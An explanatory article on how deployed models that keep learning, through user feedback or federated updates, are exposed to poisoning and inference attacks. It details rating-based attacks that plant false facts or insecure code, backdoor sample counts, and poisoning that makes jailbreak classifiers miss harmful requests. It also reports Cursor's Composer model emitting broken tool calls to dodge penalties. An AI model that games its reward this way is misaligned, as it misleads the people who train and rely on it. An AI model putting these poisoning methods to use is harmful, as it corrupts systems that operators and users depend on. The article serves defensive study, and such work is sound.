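# How online learning and federated learning expose deployed deep learning systems to poisoning and inference attacks

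## How deployed models keep learning and who can influence the updates

In online learning, a model continues training after its release on data that arrives from its use. In federated learning, many devices or organisations, known as clients, compute changes to a shared model on their own data and send those changes to a server, which combines them. Companies use these methods to improve phone keyboards, coding assistants and drug-discovery tools with data that would otherwise be hard to collect. Both methods give people outside the operator's control some influence over the model, and both can expose one participant's data to another. Attackers can poison the model by supplying data, ratings or updates chosen to make it behave as they want, or they can carry out inference attacks, in which they try to learn about the training data from updates, model versions or outputs.

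### Parameters, gradients and updates

A deep learning model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose outcome depends on a set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training finds values for them. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, and computes the gradient: the direction and size of the parameter change that would most increase that error. It then moves the parameters a small step the opposite way,

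$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, g$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$, the learning rate, for the size of the step. An update is the resulting change, whether it comes from one such step or from hundreds. Engineers use the same word for the message that carries the change from one machine to another.

Because the gradient depends on the training examples, anyone who chooses those examples can influence the model's parameters, which makes poisoning possible. Inference attacks rely on the same dependence, since anyone who sees how the parameters changed has evidence about the examples.

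An operator trains and tests a frozen model before releasing it, and its parameters then stay fixed until the next release. Users can still find inputs that cause errors, but one user's session does not change the answers another user gets. An attacker can poison a frozen model only by reaching its training data before release. If the model keeps learning, the attacker gets a new chance with every version, through the same text box or keyboard that other users have.

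### The feedback loop

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an unusually full account of such a loop at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. The model runs at every user action and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The software turns the programmer's response to each suggestion into a numerical reward. In Jain's simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key and −0.25 otherwise, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so training pushes the model to show nothing when $p$ is below 0.25.

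The training program then estimates how the parameters should move to raise the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\cdot R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the suggestion, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gave that suggestion, and $R$ is the reward. For each logged suggestion, Cursor computes the parameter change that would make it more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results over the log. Because the goal is to raise a reward rather than lower an error, the update moves the parameters along this gradient instead of against it. The estimate is valid only for suggestions that the current version produced, so Cursor has to deploy the new version and start logging again. In September 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

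The user supplies two of the three inputs to that formula, the code and the reaction, and the model supplies the suggestion. If requests arrive at an even rate, 400 million a day comes to 25 to 33 million per pass through the loop, so a single account contributes a tiny share of the total. Its share may be much larger among requests that involve one rarely used software library.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the updated model. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours.

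The loop has gone wrong even without an attacker. Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command, and the pipeline originally discarded examples with malformed calls. Broken calls therefore carried no penalty, and the model learned to emit them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues find such episodes somewhat reassuring, because real users with work to do are hard to fool and each trick the model finds becomes a bug report. That is reasonable when users react honestly, but if a user deliberately accepts bad code, that response enters the same reward data as everyone else's, and its reward of 0.75 does not distinguish it from an honest acceptance.

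Whether a user's reactions are used for training depends on account settings and contracts. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's policy has been to train its models on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ tiers of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. The data include prompts, accepted or edited suggestions, the code around the cursor and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the interaction data may come from work in a private repository, although the company does not train on the repository's stored contents. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, edits and code from an account unless Privacy Mode is on, in which case it trains on none of the account's data.

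Rules like these protect the data of people who opt out, but they do not stop a poisoner, who will leave data sharing on. A business customer whose data is excluded may also still run a model influenced by other users' reactions.

A rating can also give the developer much more data than the vote itself. When a user of the chatbot Claude presses thumbs up or thumbs down, its maker, Anthropic, stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Removing the link helps protect the user's privacy, but it could also make it harder to trace repeated hostile ratings to one account.

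In both of Cursor's loops, the company collects reactions and periodically trains on them as a batch. However short the cycle, the company can filter the data and test the updated model before anyone uses it. A model that updates at every input leaves no time for these checks. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a demonstration from a reinforcement-learning project, comes close to this. The developers altered a code-completion plug-in so that pressing Tab reports an acceptance, while making any other edit or not pressing Tab for ten seconds reports a rejection, even if the programmer has only looked away. Each report goes to the trainer for an immediate update. Any screening in such a system has to happen as examples arrive, with no later batch to compare them against.

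### A federated round

Federated learning moves the training to where the data is. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term, along with what is still the standard combining rule, Federated Averaging or FedAvg. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a template for the process that most systems follow, with variations:

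1. The server selects some of the eligible clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client trains on its own data, for one step or many, and arrives at its own version of the parameters.
4. Each client sends back its update, the difference between its version and the one it downloaded.
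5. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model, and broadcasts the result at the start of the next round.

FedAvg weights each client by its amount of data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

The shared parameters at round $t$ are $w_t$, client $k$'s update is $\Delta_k$, that client's number of examples is $n_k$, and $n$ is the total number of examples over the $K$ clients in the round. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as a weighted average of the clients' full parameters, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one.

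Suppose two clients train a model with a single parameter, currently 1.0. Client A holds 100 examples and client B holds 300, so the server weights their updates by 0.25 and 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.1, A computes a gradient of −2 and changes its copy of the parameter to 1.2, an update of +0.2. B computes a gradient of +2 and changes its copy to 0.8, an update of −0.2. The server calculates 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so the new parameter is 0.9. For a real model, the server repeats this calculation for millions of parameters.

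Suppose A wants the parameter to be 2.0 and can guess what B will send. The formula doesn't limit the size of an update, so A sends +4.6, and the average is 1.15 − 0.15 = +1.0. A could also inflate its example count, because the server never sees the data and can't check the figure of 100.

A could also follow the rules and infer B's update by subtraction. It knows the old parameter, the new one and its own update. If it also knows the weights used in the average, it can calculate B's exact update, (−0.1 − 0.05) / 0.75 = −0.2, and from that B's gradient. With thousands of clients in the round, the same subtraction gives only a combination of all the other clients' updates, which reveals far less about any one of them.

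Plain FedAvg remains common. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 federated platforms and simulators from industry and academia. All 14 offer FedAvg, and for 11 of them the survey lists no security guarantee, such as a combining rule built to resist hostile updates.

### Millions of phones or a dozen institutions

A client's influence depends heavily on how many clients there are. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device federated learning, which involves a million to ten billion phones or other devices, from cross-silo federated learning, which typically involves 2 to 100 organisations. A cross-device server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices per round and cannot address a particular one, and each device will probably take part only once in a training task. Organisations in a cross-silo project are individually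 identifiable, stay online and usually take part in every round.

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented cross-device case. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google's earlier system trained a Japanese language model over 3,000 rounds in 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed. If all phones are weighted equally, each one contributes roughly 0.015% of a round's update. For an English model trained on the same system, a single device could have taken part up to eight times in 5,000 rounds.

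Cross-silo projects instead link organizations, such as drug companies or banks. Eli Lilly lets selected biotech companies run its models on their own infrastructure and send back only model updates, according to *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025). Lilly then combines the updates and redistributes an improved version, according to Drug Discovery News. Swift, the bank-messaging network, has tested fraud detection with banks including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, using federated learning in one scenario. The trials involved 13 institutions and 10 million transactions, according to Broker News' *Swift and ANZ collaborate on AI fraud detection initiative*.

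If 13 banks with equal amounts of data joined a round, each bank's update would make up 7.7% of the average, 500 times a Gboard phone's share. But a consortium can have contracts with its members and knows which one to contact about a problem.

In the system that Daly and colleagues now use for Google's Gboard, a phone uploads encrypted training examples instead of an update. Programs do all the training inside secure enclaves, which are server hardware designed to hide running code and data even from the server's operator. Only programs named in a published policy can obtain the decryption keys. For the Japanese model, Google gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained on all of them.

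This changes the risks in two ways. A hacked phone can no longer send an arbitrary update, because the enclave computes the updates, but it can still upload poisoned examples. And the secrecy of the raw data now depends on the enclave. In 2019, Avent and colleagues called sending raw examples to an enclave "strongly dispreferred" to sending gradients, because a broken enclave would expose the examples themselves. Daniel Ramage and Zachary Garrett co-wrote both the 2019 work and the 2026 paper, which acknowledges that current enclaves have known limitations. In exchange, Google gets a privacy guarantee that outsiders can check.

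The meaning of "federated" has broadened. Under the 2019 definition, raw data stays on the client. Google's 2024 definition requires only that clients keep control over their data and the programs that may use it. Anyone assessing a system called federated should therefore check exactly what leaves the device.

### Attack surface and kinds of attack

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. McMahan and colleagues expected federated learning to shrink it to "only the device, rather than the device and the cloud." Three years later, Avent and colleagues warned that federated learning may introduce new attack surfaces at training time. Both can be right because the earlier paper was concerned with the theft of user data from a central server, which is impossible if the server never held the data. The later warning concerns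 the model, which now takes changes from a large population of unvetted machines.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides poisoning by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, which is possible in every kind of learning. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the parameters, which in federated learning means sending a malicious update. Model poisoning is more powerful because a client that writes its own update can send anything, while a client that runs the prescribed program on poisoned data can only send updates that some dataset would produce. Avent and colleagues conclude that an effective defence against malicious updates from a client that can inspect the model would also stop data poisoning. Security researchers call a client that may send anything, through malice or a fault, a Byzantine client.

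Some attackers poison a model to ruin its accuracy. Others plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, so the model still passes ordinary tests. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training photos of green cars and labels them as birds. The image classifier then labels any green car with that mark as a bird. NIST describes backdoors as requiring control over both the training data and the later input. That is too narrow for federated learning, where researchers have also built "semantic" backdoors that make the model classify every green car as a bird, with or without a mark. The attacker doesn't need to alter the input, because ordinary users trigger the backdoor when they submit a photo of a green car.

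Membership inference attacks determine whether a given record was in the training data, while gradient inversion attacks reconstruct training examples from the gradient or update computed on them. In a simple case that McMahan and colleagues noted in 2016, a model takes word counts as its input, and the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

### Five positions

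The operator's first task is to fill in the table below for their own system, based on what each party can technically do, not what it has promised. A client and a fellow client are the same kind of participant, but the client wants to change the model, while the fellow client wants to learn about the rest of the group.

| Position | Can send | Can see | Attack that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a model that trains on feedback | Prompts, text or code; ratings; acceptances, rejections and silence | The model's answers | Data poisoning, including backdoors, through chosen inputs and reactions |
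| Client in federated learning | Any update at all, with a claimed number of examples | The shared parameters in every round it joins | Data or update poisoning, to plant a backdoor or ruin accuracy |
| Server | The parameters and training program that clients download | Every client's update, unless secure aggregation hides it | Gradient inversion and membership inference against individual clients; direct changes to the model |
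| Fellow client | Its own update, honest or not | The parameters before and after a round and, by subtraction, the others' combined update | Inference about other clients' data |
| Outsider comparing versions | Queries | Answers from successive versions; the full parameters if the model ships to devices | Inference about data that entered training between two versions |

Published lists disagree only on the server row. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists inference attacks for the server but not targeted or untargeted attacks on the model, even though its own list of roles includes a hostile server that manipulates the global parameters. Avent and colleagues consider both kinds of attack on the model easy for anyone who compromises the server. It is safer to assume that whoever controls the server can also attack the model, whether that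 is a dishonest company, a rogue employee or an intruder.

One person can hold several positions. The owner of a phone in a cross-device system is a client, a fellow client to the other participants, and an outsider who can compare model versions each time the app updates. A Cursor user supplies training data and sees each new version within hours. Clients from past rounds can also pass what they saw to clients in later rounds, and one attacker may run many accounts.

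The table's rows depend on the system's design. Cursor's loop has no federated clients, but the company holds the interaction data, so its server row has to cover everyone with access to the logs. In Google's enclave system, the client sends examples instead of updates, and the operator sees which uploads go into each round but not what they contain. An entry should be removed only when a technical mechanism rules it out. A policy that forbids staff to read client updates doesn't change the server row, but secure aggregation does remove an entry, because this cryptographic protocol shows the server only the sum of the updates.

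## Poisoning a model that is retrained on user feedback

When a user reports an email as spam, the mail provider gets a training example made up of the message and the user's label. Chatbot ratings work similarly. The company stores the prompt, the answer and a label, +1 for a thumbs-up or −1 for a thumbs-down, and later trains the model to make upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. For training methods that need comparisons, the company pairs a preferred answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt. Nobody checks most of these labels, because the company collects them to avoid paying people to judge the answers.

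### Spam filters

Spam filters had this problem long before chatbots did. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular free filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker could send mail but could not control the labels, and every attack message entered training correctly labelled as spam.

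The attack worked because of how SpamBayes scores words. Before some smoothing, the score of a word $w$ is

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word and $h_w$ is the fraction of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 counts as evidence of spam. Take a mailbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word that appears in 10 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.002 / 0.022, or 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 spam messages that all include the word, $s_w$ rises to 111 / 5,101 and the score to 0.52, so a word that used to vouch for a message no longer does. The attacker can do this to tens of thousands of words at once by pasting a whole dictionary into each message.

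With 101 such messages, 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were very long. At 2% of messages, the attack mail contained over six times as much text as everything else in the mailbox. Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, in which a contractor tries to keep a rival's bid from reaching the customer. The attacker sent 300 messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and guessed only 30% of the words in the bid, yet the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted emails.

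Spammers have attacked the labels too. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, writes that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter in their favour. They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't report whether any of them succeeded, but they show that people will organise false feedback at scale when there is money in it.

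### Teaching a chatbot false answers with ratings

Unlike a spammer, who writes the text that a filter learns from, a chatbot user writes only the prompt and rates the model's answer. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026) that these ratings can do more than reinforce what the model already does. Their attacker has an ordinary account and controls only the prompt and the rating. The attacker writes a prompt that leaves the model about evenly split between a true answer and a false one, then upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one.

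Most of their experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a training method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,(r - z_0)\big)\right], \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $f$ the rating, +1 or −1. The probability $\pi_\theta$ comes from the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from a frozen reference copy, so $r$ measures how much more likely the answer has become. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model reacts, and $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted from the copy overall. Training therefore pushes $r$ up for upvoted answers and down for downvoted ones.

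Hillel and colleagues explain the even split by saying that the attack picks prompts where $r$ starts near zero. But if the reference is a copy of the starting model, as it usually is, $r$ starts at exactly zero for every prompt. A simplified calculation gives a better reason. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability $p = \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is a single adjustable score. At the start of training, an upvote on the false answer pushes $s$ up in proportion to $1-p$, the derivative of $\log p$. A downvote on the true answer pushes it up in proportion to $p$. The attacker sees the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$, so the average push per prompt is proportional to

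$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.5. At $p = 0.05$ or $p = 0.95$ it is 0.095, about a fifth as much. The attacker rarely has anything to upvote if the model almost never gives the false answer, and an upvote changes very little if the model almost always gives it.

The attacker's odd prompt easily got models to give the false answer some of the time. GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47%. Zephyr-7B-beta, the open model behind the main results, included it in 68% of answers. But other users won't type that prompt, so the preference for the false answer has to transfer to the plain question during training. It transferred more reliably when the attacker added the plain question to the end of the prompt.

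The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and represented feedback from honest users. In the two-choice tests, the model chose between a true and a false statement, or between secure and insecure code. In the open tests, it answered a question or wrote a program.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Test | Result |
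|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that an invented animal exists | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 5% before; 51% after, or 65% with the plain question added |
| The same, trained with DPO instead of KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 11% |
| The same, trained with DPO instead of KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open | 5% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 34% before, 81% after |
| False financial news | 100 plus 10,000 clean | Two choices | 34% before, 73% after |
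| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open | 60% |
| False claims | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open | 16% |

The insecure-code result is the most worrying for an operator. The planted flaw makes a program skip checking that it is connected to the right server, which lets an attacker intercept the traffic. The model could already write code this way, and the ratings only had to make it the default. Scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark stayed about the same, so a standard capability test before release would not have caught the change.

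When the poisoned model had to choose between two statements, it often picked the planted false fact, but when asked openly it mostly gave the answer it had known before. Hillel and colleagues found this in every training set they tried, with 1,000 to 5,000 examples and 10% to 40% of them poisoned. Even when half of a 10,000-example set was poisoned, only 16% of open answers contained the false claim. An attacker who can submit 5,000 ratings, half of all feedback, is not a typical user. The obstacle seems to be the attacker's limited access rather than the training method, because when the researchers put the plain question and the false answer directly into the training data, 93% of open answers repeated the falsehood.

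The experimental setup also differs from a real product. The main results come from one model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A script built the logs and assigned the labels, with no human raters. A commercial system might also discard odd prompts or limit each user's ratings, and the experiments tested neither step.

The result for DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common method that learns from pairs of answers, is also much weaker than the paper suggests. Hillel and colleagues call the effect "comparable" to KTO's, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. DPO is still not a reliable defence. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 21 models on preference pairs. In one experiment, they edited the preferred answers in 3% of the pairs to mention a particular brand or political topic whenever the prompt contained a trigger, a phrase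 that sets off a backdoor. Averaged over four topics, the trigger raised the rate of such mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b, 67 points in Llama-2-7b and less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and the effect grew roughly log-linearly with the poisoned share.

The attacker in Fu and colleagues' study could rewrite answers, which a person who only rates them can't do. Poisoning the model is harder for an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed set of comparisons. Flipping labels affects the trained model indirectly, and the effect is difficult to predict, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

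### Number or share

Operators often assume that honest feedback will drown out a few hostile users. In Hillel and colleagues' financial-news test it didn't: 100 poisoned examples still had a large effect among 10,000 clean ones. There is a simple reason to expect this. If training passes over each example once, with learning rate $\eta$ and batches of $B$ examples, the poisoned examples together move the parameters by roughly

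$$\Delta w_{\text{poison}} \approx -\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N_p} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient on poisoned example $i$ and $N_p$ is the number of such examples. The number of clean examples doesn't appear. More clean data means that a smaller part of each batch is poisoned, but it also means more batches. Clean examples undo the damage only if their own gradients point the other way, and feedback about cooking or travel has little reason to oppose a false claim about interest rates.

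In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

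The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

This is closer to the position of a company that trains on ratings, but one feature of the design favours the conclusion. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data by changing only the number of harmless instructions. For every harmful request with a trigger, which the model learned to answer, they included one without a trigger, which it learned to refuse. The extra data therefore had almost nothing to do with the backdoor. If an attacker promoted a false claim about a popular subject, the training data would also include honest ratings on that subject,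 and neither Souly's nor Hillel's experiments measured how well those would counteract the claim. Rare subjects are probably easier to target.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) varied the number and the proportion of poisoned examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs, each of which tried to plant a hidden action in a four-billion-parameter agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. This supports measuring the threat by the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion, although the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so an attack that fails in one retraining run may still succeed in the next.

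More complicated behaviour seems to need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, with poisoning rates as low as 0.0005%. If the rate refers to tokens, that is about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At that rate, and even at 0.01%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later training stages. These were single runs, but they tested whether a backdoor planted in the first training stage survives the rest, which Souly and colleagues had left open. Souly and colleagues did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoor.

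Clean data can even help the attacker. In an experiment from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the fine-tuning data, the copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't.

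Their proposed explanation is that the model needs clean examples without the name Michael for comparison, because nothing links the odd behaviour to the name in particular if every training example mentions it. In a training set of fixed size, the effect peaked when 30% of the examples were poisoned and vanished at 100%. Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, so the count matters here too. An operator therefore can't clear a suspicious batch of feedback by training a test model on that batch alone. The test has to include the clean data that the batch will be mixed with.

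All these counts refer to examples that reach training. In a log of 25 million requests, about one cycle of Cursor's loop, 250 hostile interactions would make up 0.001%. If a company trained on the whole log, those 250 would still be a reason to worry, because the number of examples an attack needs is nearly constant. If it trained on a random sample of one million, only about ten of them would be included. With sampling, the attacker's share of the log matters again, and a company with plenty of feedback loses little by doing it. Sampling protects less if the company oversamples rare subjects, because the attacker can concentrate there. Limiting ratings per user reduces the count directly, provided the attacker can't open more accounts.

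### Poison spread over several training stages

A model usually learns from other outside data as well as user feedback. A company may buy example answers from one supplier, collect comparisons from another and then add its users' ratings. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker can poison the data at more than one of these stages.

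The experiment started with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The training data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, and some were poisoned to create a backdoor that makes the model comply when a request contains a trigger phrase. Poisoning 90 of these examples, or 2%, was enough for a success rate above 90%. A second stage of preference training on clean data then brought the success rate close to zero. An operator who tested the model at that point would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

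Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training had only switched it off. Their results for Qwen3 1.7B, with DPO as the second stage, were as follows:

| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Splitting the poison between the fine-tuning and preference data worked only slightly better than putting it all into DPO, because poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data alone already succeeded more than 90% of the time. The totals are hard to compare because the percentages refer to two different datasets, and half a percent of the refusals is only about 22 examples. Still, the table shows that poison in the fine-tuning data makes a given amount of poison in the preference data more effective, even though fine-tuning poison alone has no visible effect after clean DPO.

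The more striking case involves an older approach, in which a separate reward model learns from comparisons to score answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the chatbot to earn high scores. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Doing both restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest one. The attacker's ratings only had to stop preference training from suppressing a behaviour the model had learned earlier.

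This matters for a model that is retrained repeatedly, because each round of feedback starts from the parameters the last round produced. Two datasets can each look harmless when an operator tests them separately. However, a clean stage in between offers some protection. When Sanderson and colleagues put clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model, it suppressed the backdoor so well that the reward model could not revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO itself survived into the PPO stage.

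### Safety classifiers that learn from fresh attacks

Companies also retrain the classifiers that guard their chatbots. These classifiers read incoming requests and block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, along with other unwanted requests. New jailbreaks appear constantly, so a classifier that never changes soon starts to miss them. In the Rapid Response framework, which Anthropic has used in its safeguards, the defender collects jailbreaks that got past the classifier and has a language model write variants of each. The defender then trains the classifier on the results, so the training data comes from attackers.

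Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated an attack on this process in *Rapid Poison*. The attacker submits working jailbreaks with extra text that misleads the model writing the variants. The misleading variants then enter the training set labelled "unsafe". As in the SpamBayes attack, the attacker cannot access the harmless examples or change a label.

The test classifier was Llama Guard 4, an open model from Meta with 12 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini models generated the variants. The training set held 3,000 jailbreak variants and 3,000 harmless requests. Generating variants helps the defender learn quickly from a few examples, but it also multiplies an attacker's poisoned submissions. Each submitted jailbreak produced about three variants, so 18 poisoned submissions were enough to make up roughly 1% of the set.

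One version of the attack causes false alarms. With 1% poisoning, the classifier blocked every harmless multiple-choice question when the attacker targeted that format, and 98% of harmless professional law questions when the attacker targeted that subject. Without poisoning, it blocked almost none. The false-alarm rate averaged 78% across five targeted subjects, compared with 5% on subjects the attacker did not target. An attacker could use this to cut off one profession or one competitor's customers from a service, possibly with little change in the overall false-alarm rate.

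The other version makes the classifier miss real attacks. After 1% poisoning, the classifier let through up to 96% of harmful requests that contained wording the attacker had chosen in advance. Similar wording that had never appeared in the training data worked just as well. The backdoor also worked for types of jailbreak that the same round of retraining was supposed to stop.

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, a language model screened submissions before the variant-writing step. It missed about 10% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. At that rate, an attacker would need to send around 180 poisoned jailbreaks to get 18 through, which is still feasible. The second defence replaced the variant-writing model with Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. This worked better, cutting false alarms on professional law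 from 98% to zero.

That second result comes from a single target and fixed attack text, and other researchers have since broken SecAlign with attacks that adapt to it. SecAlign also blocks only one route into the training data. When Huang and colleagues skipped the variant-writing step and inserted the same kind of poisoned example directly, the classifier still learned to miss harmful requests, as did Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier.

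## Poisoning a model that updates while it is in use

In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, an operator could have searched the log for poisoned ratings before training. When a model updates at every input, the operator has no batch to inspect beforehand, and each change takes effect before the next request. The attacker can also choose when to send each example, and the timing can matter as much as the number of examples.

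### Why order matters

Take a very simple learner, a single number $w$ that tracks the typical value of its inputs:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.1\,(x_t - w_t)$$

Each input $x_t$ moves the estimate $w$ a tenth of the way towards $x_t$. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 on the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_t-w)^2$. Suppose every honest input is 0, the estimate starts at 0, and the attacker submits inputs of 1 to move it towards 1. One poisoned input moves the estimate to 0.1, two in a row to 0.19, and $n$ in a row to $1 - 0.9^n$. Ten in a row move it to 0.65.

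If the attacker instead sends one input in ten, the nine honest inputs in between reverse most of each poisoned input's effect. In the long run the estimate cycles between 0.06 and 0.15, averaging 0.10. So ten poisoned inputs in a hundred can move the estimate by 65% or by about 10%, depending on when they arrive. A company that collected all hundred inputs and averaged them would get 0.10 whatever their order, and might notice the ten identical values.

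The effect of the burst fades quickly. Ten honest inputs lower the estimate from 0.65 to 0.23, and ten more lower it to 0.08. The attack can still succeed if the attacker only needs the model to be wrong briefly, and the model may look normal again by the time anyone investigates.

Many training programs shrink the learning rate over time, which shifts the best time for an attack from late to early. If the rate is $0.1/t$ at the $t$-th input, ten poisoned inputs at the start move the estimate by 26%, and a 16% shift remains after 1,000 honest inputs. The same ten inputs sent after those 1,000 would move it by 0.1%.

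### Planning an attack on a stream

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) found a similar pattern in simple linear classifiers. The classifiers learned from streams of 400 examples, on tasks such as detecting spam and telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could alter a limited number of examples, chosen by calculating how a change to each one would affect all the later updates.

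When the attacker cared only about the final model and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the most effective attacks altered examples near the end of the stream. When the rate fell quickly, they altered examples at the start. The most effective attacks also tended to start early when the attacker wanted every intermediate version of the model to perform badly. Attacks that ignored the order of the stream and attacks that only flipped labels were less effective.

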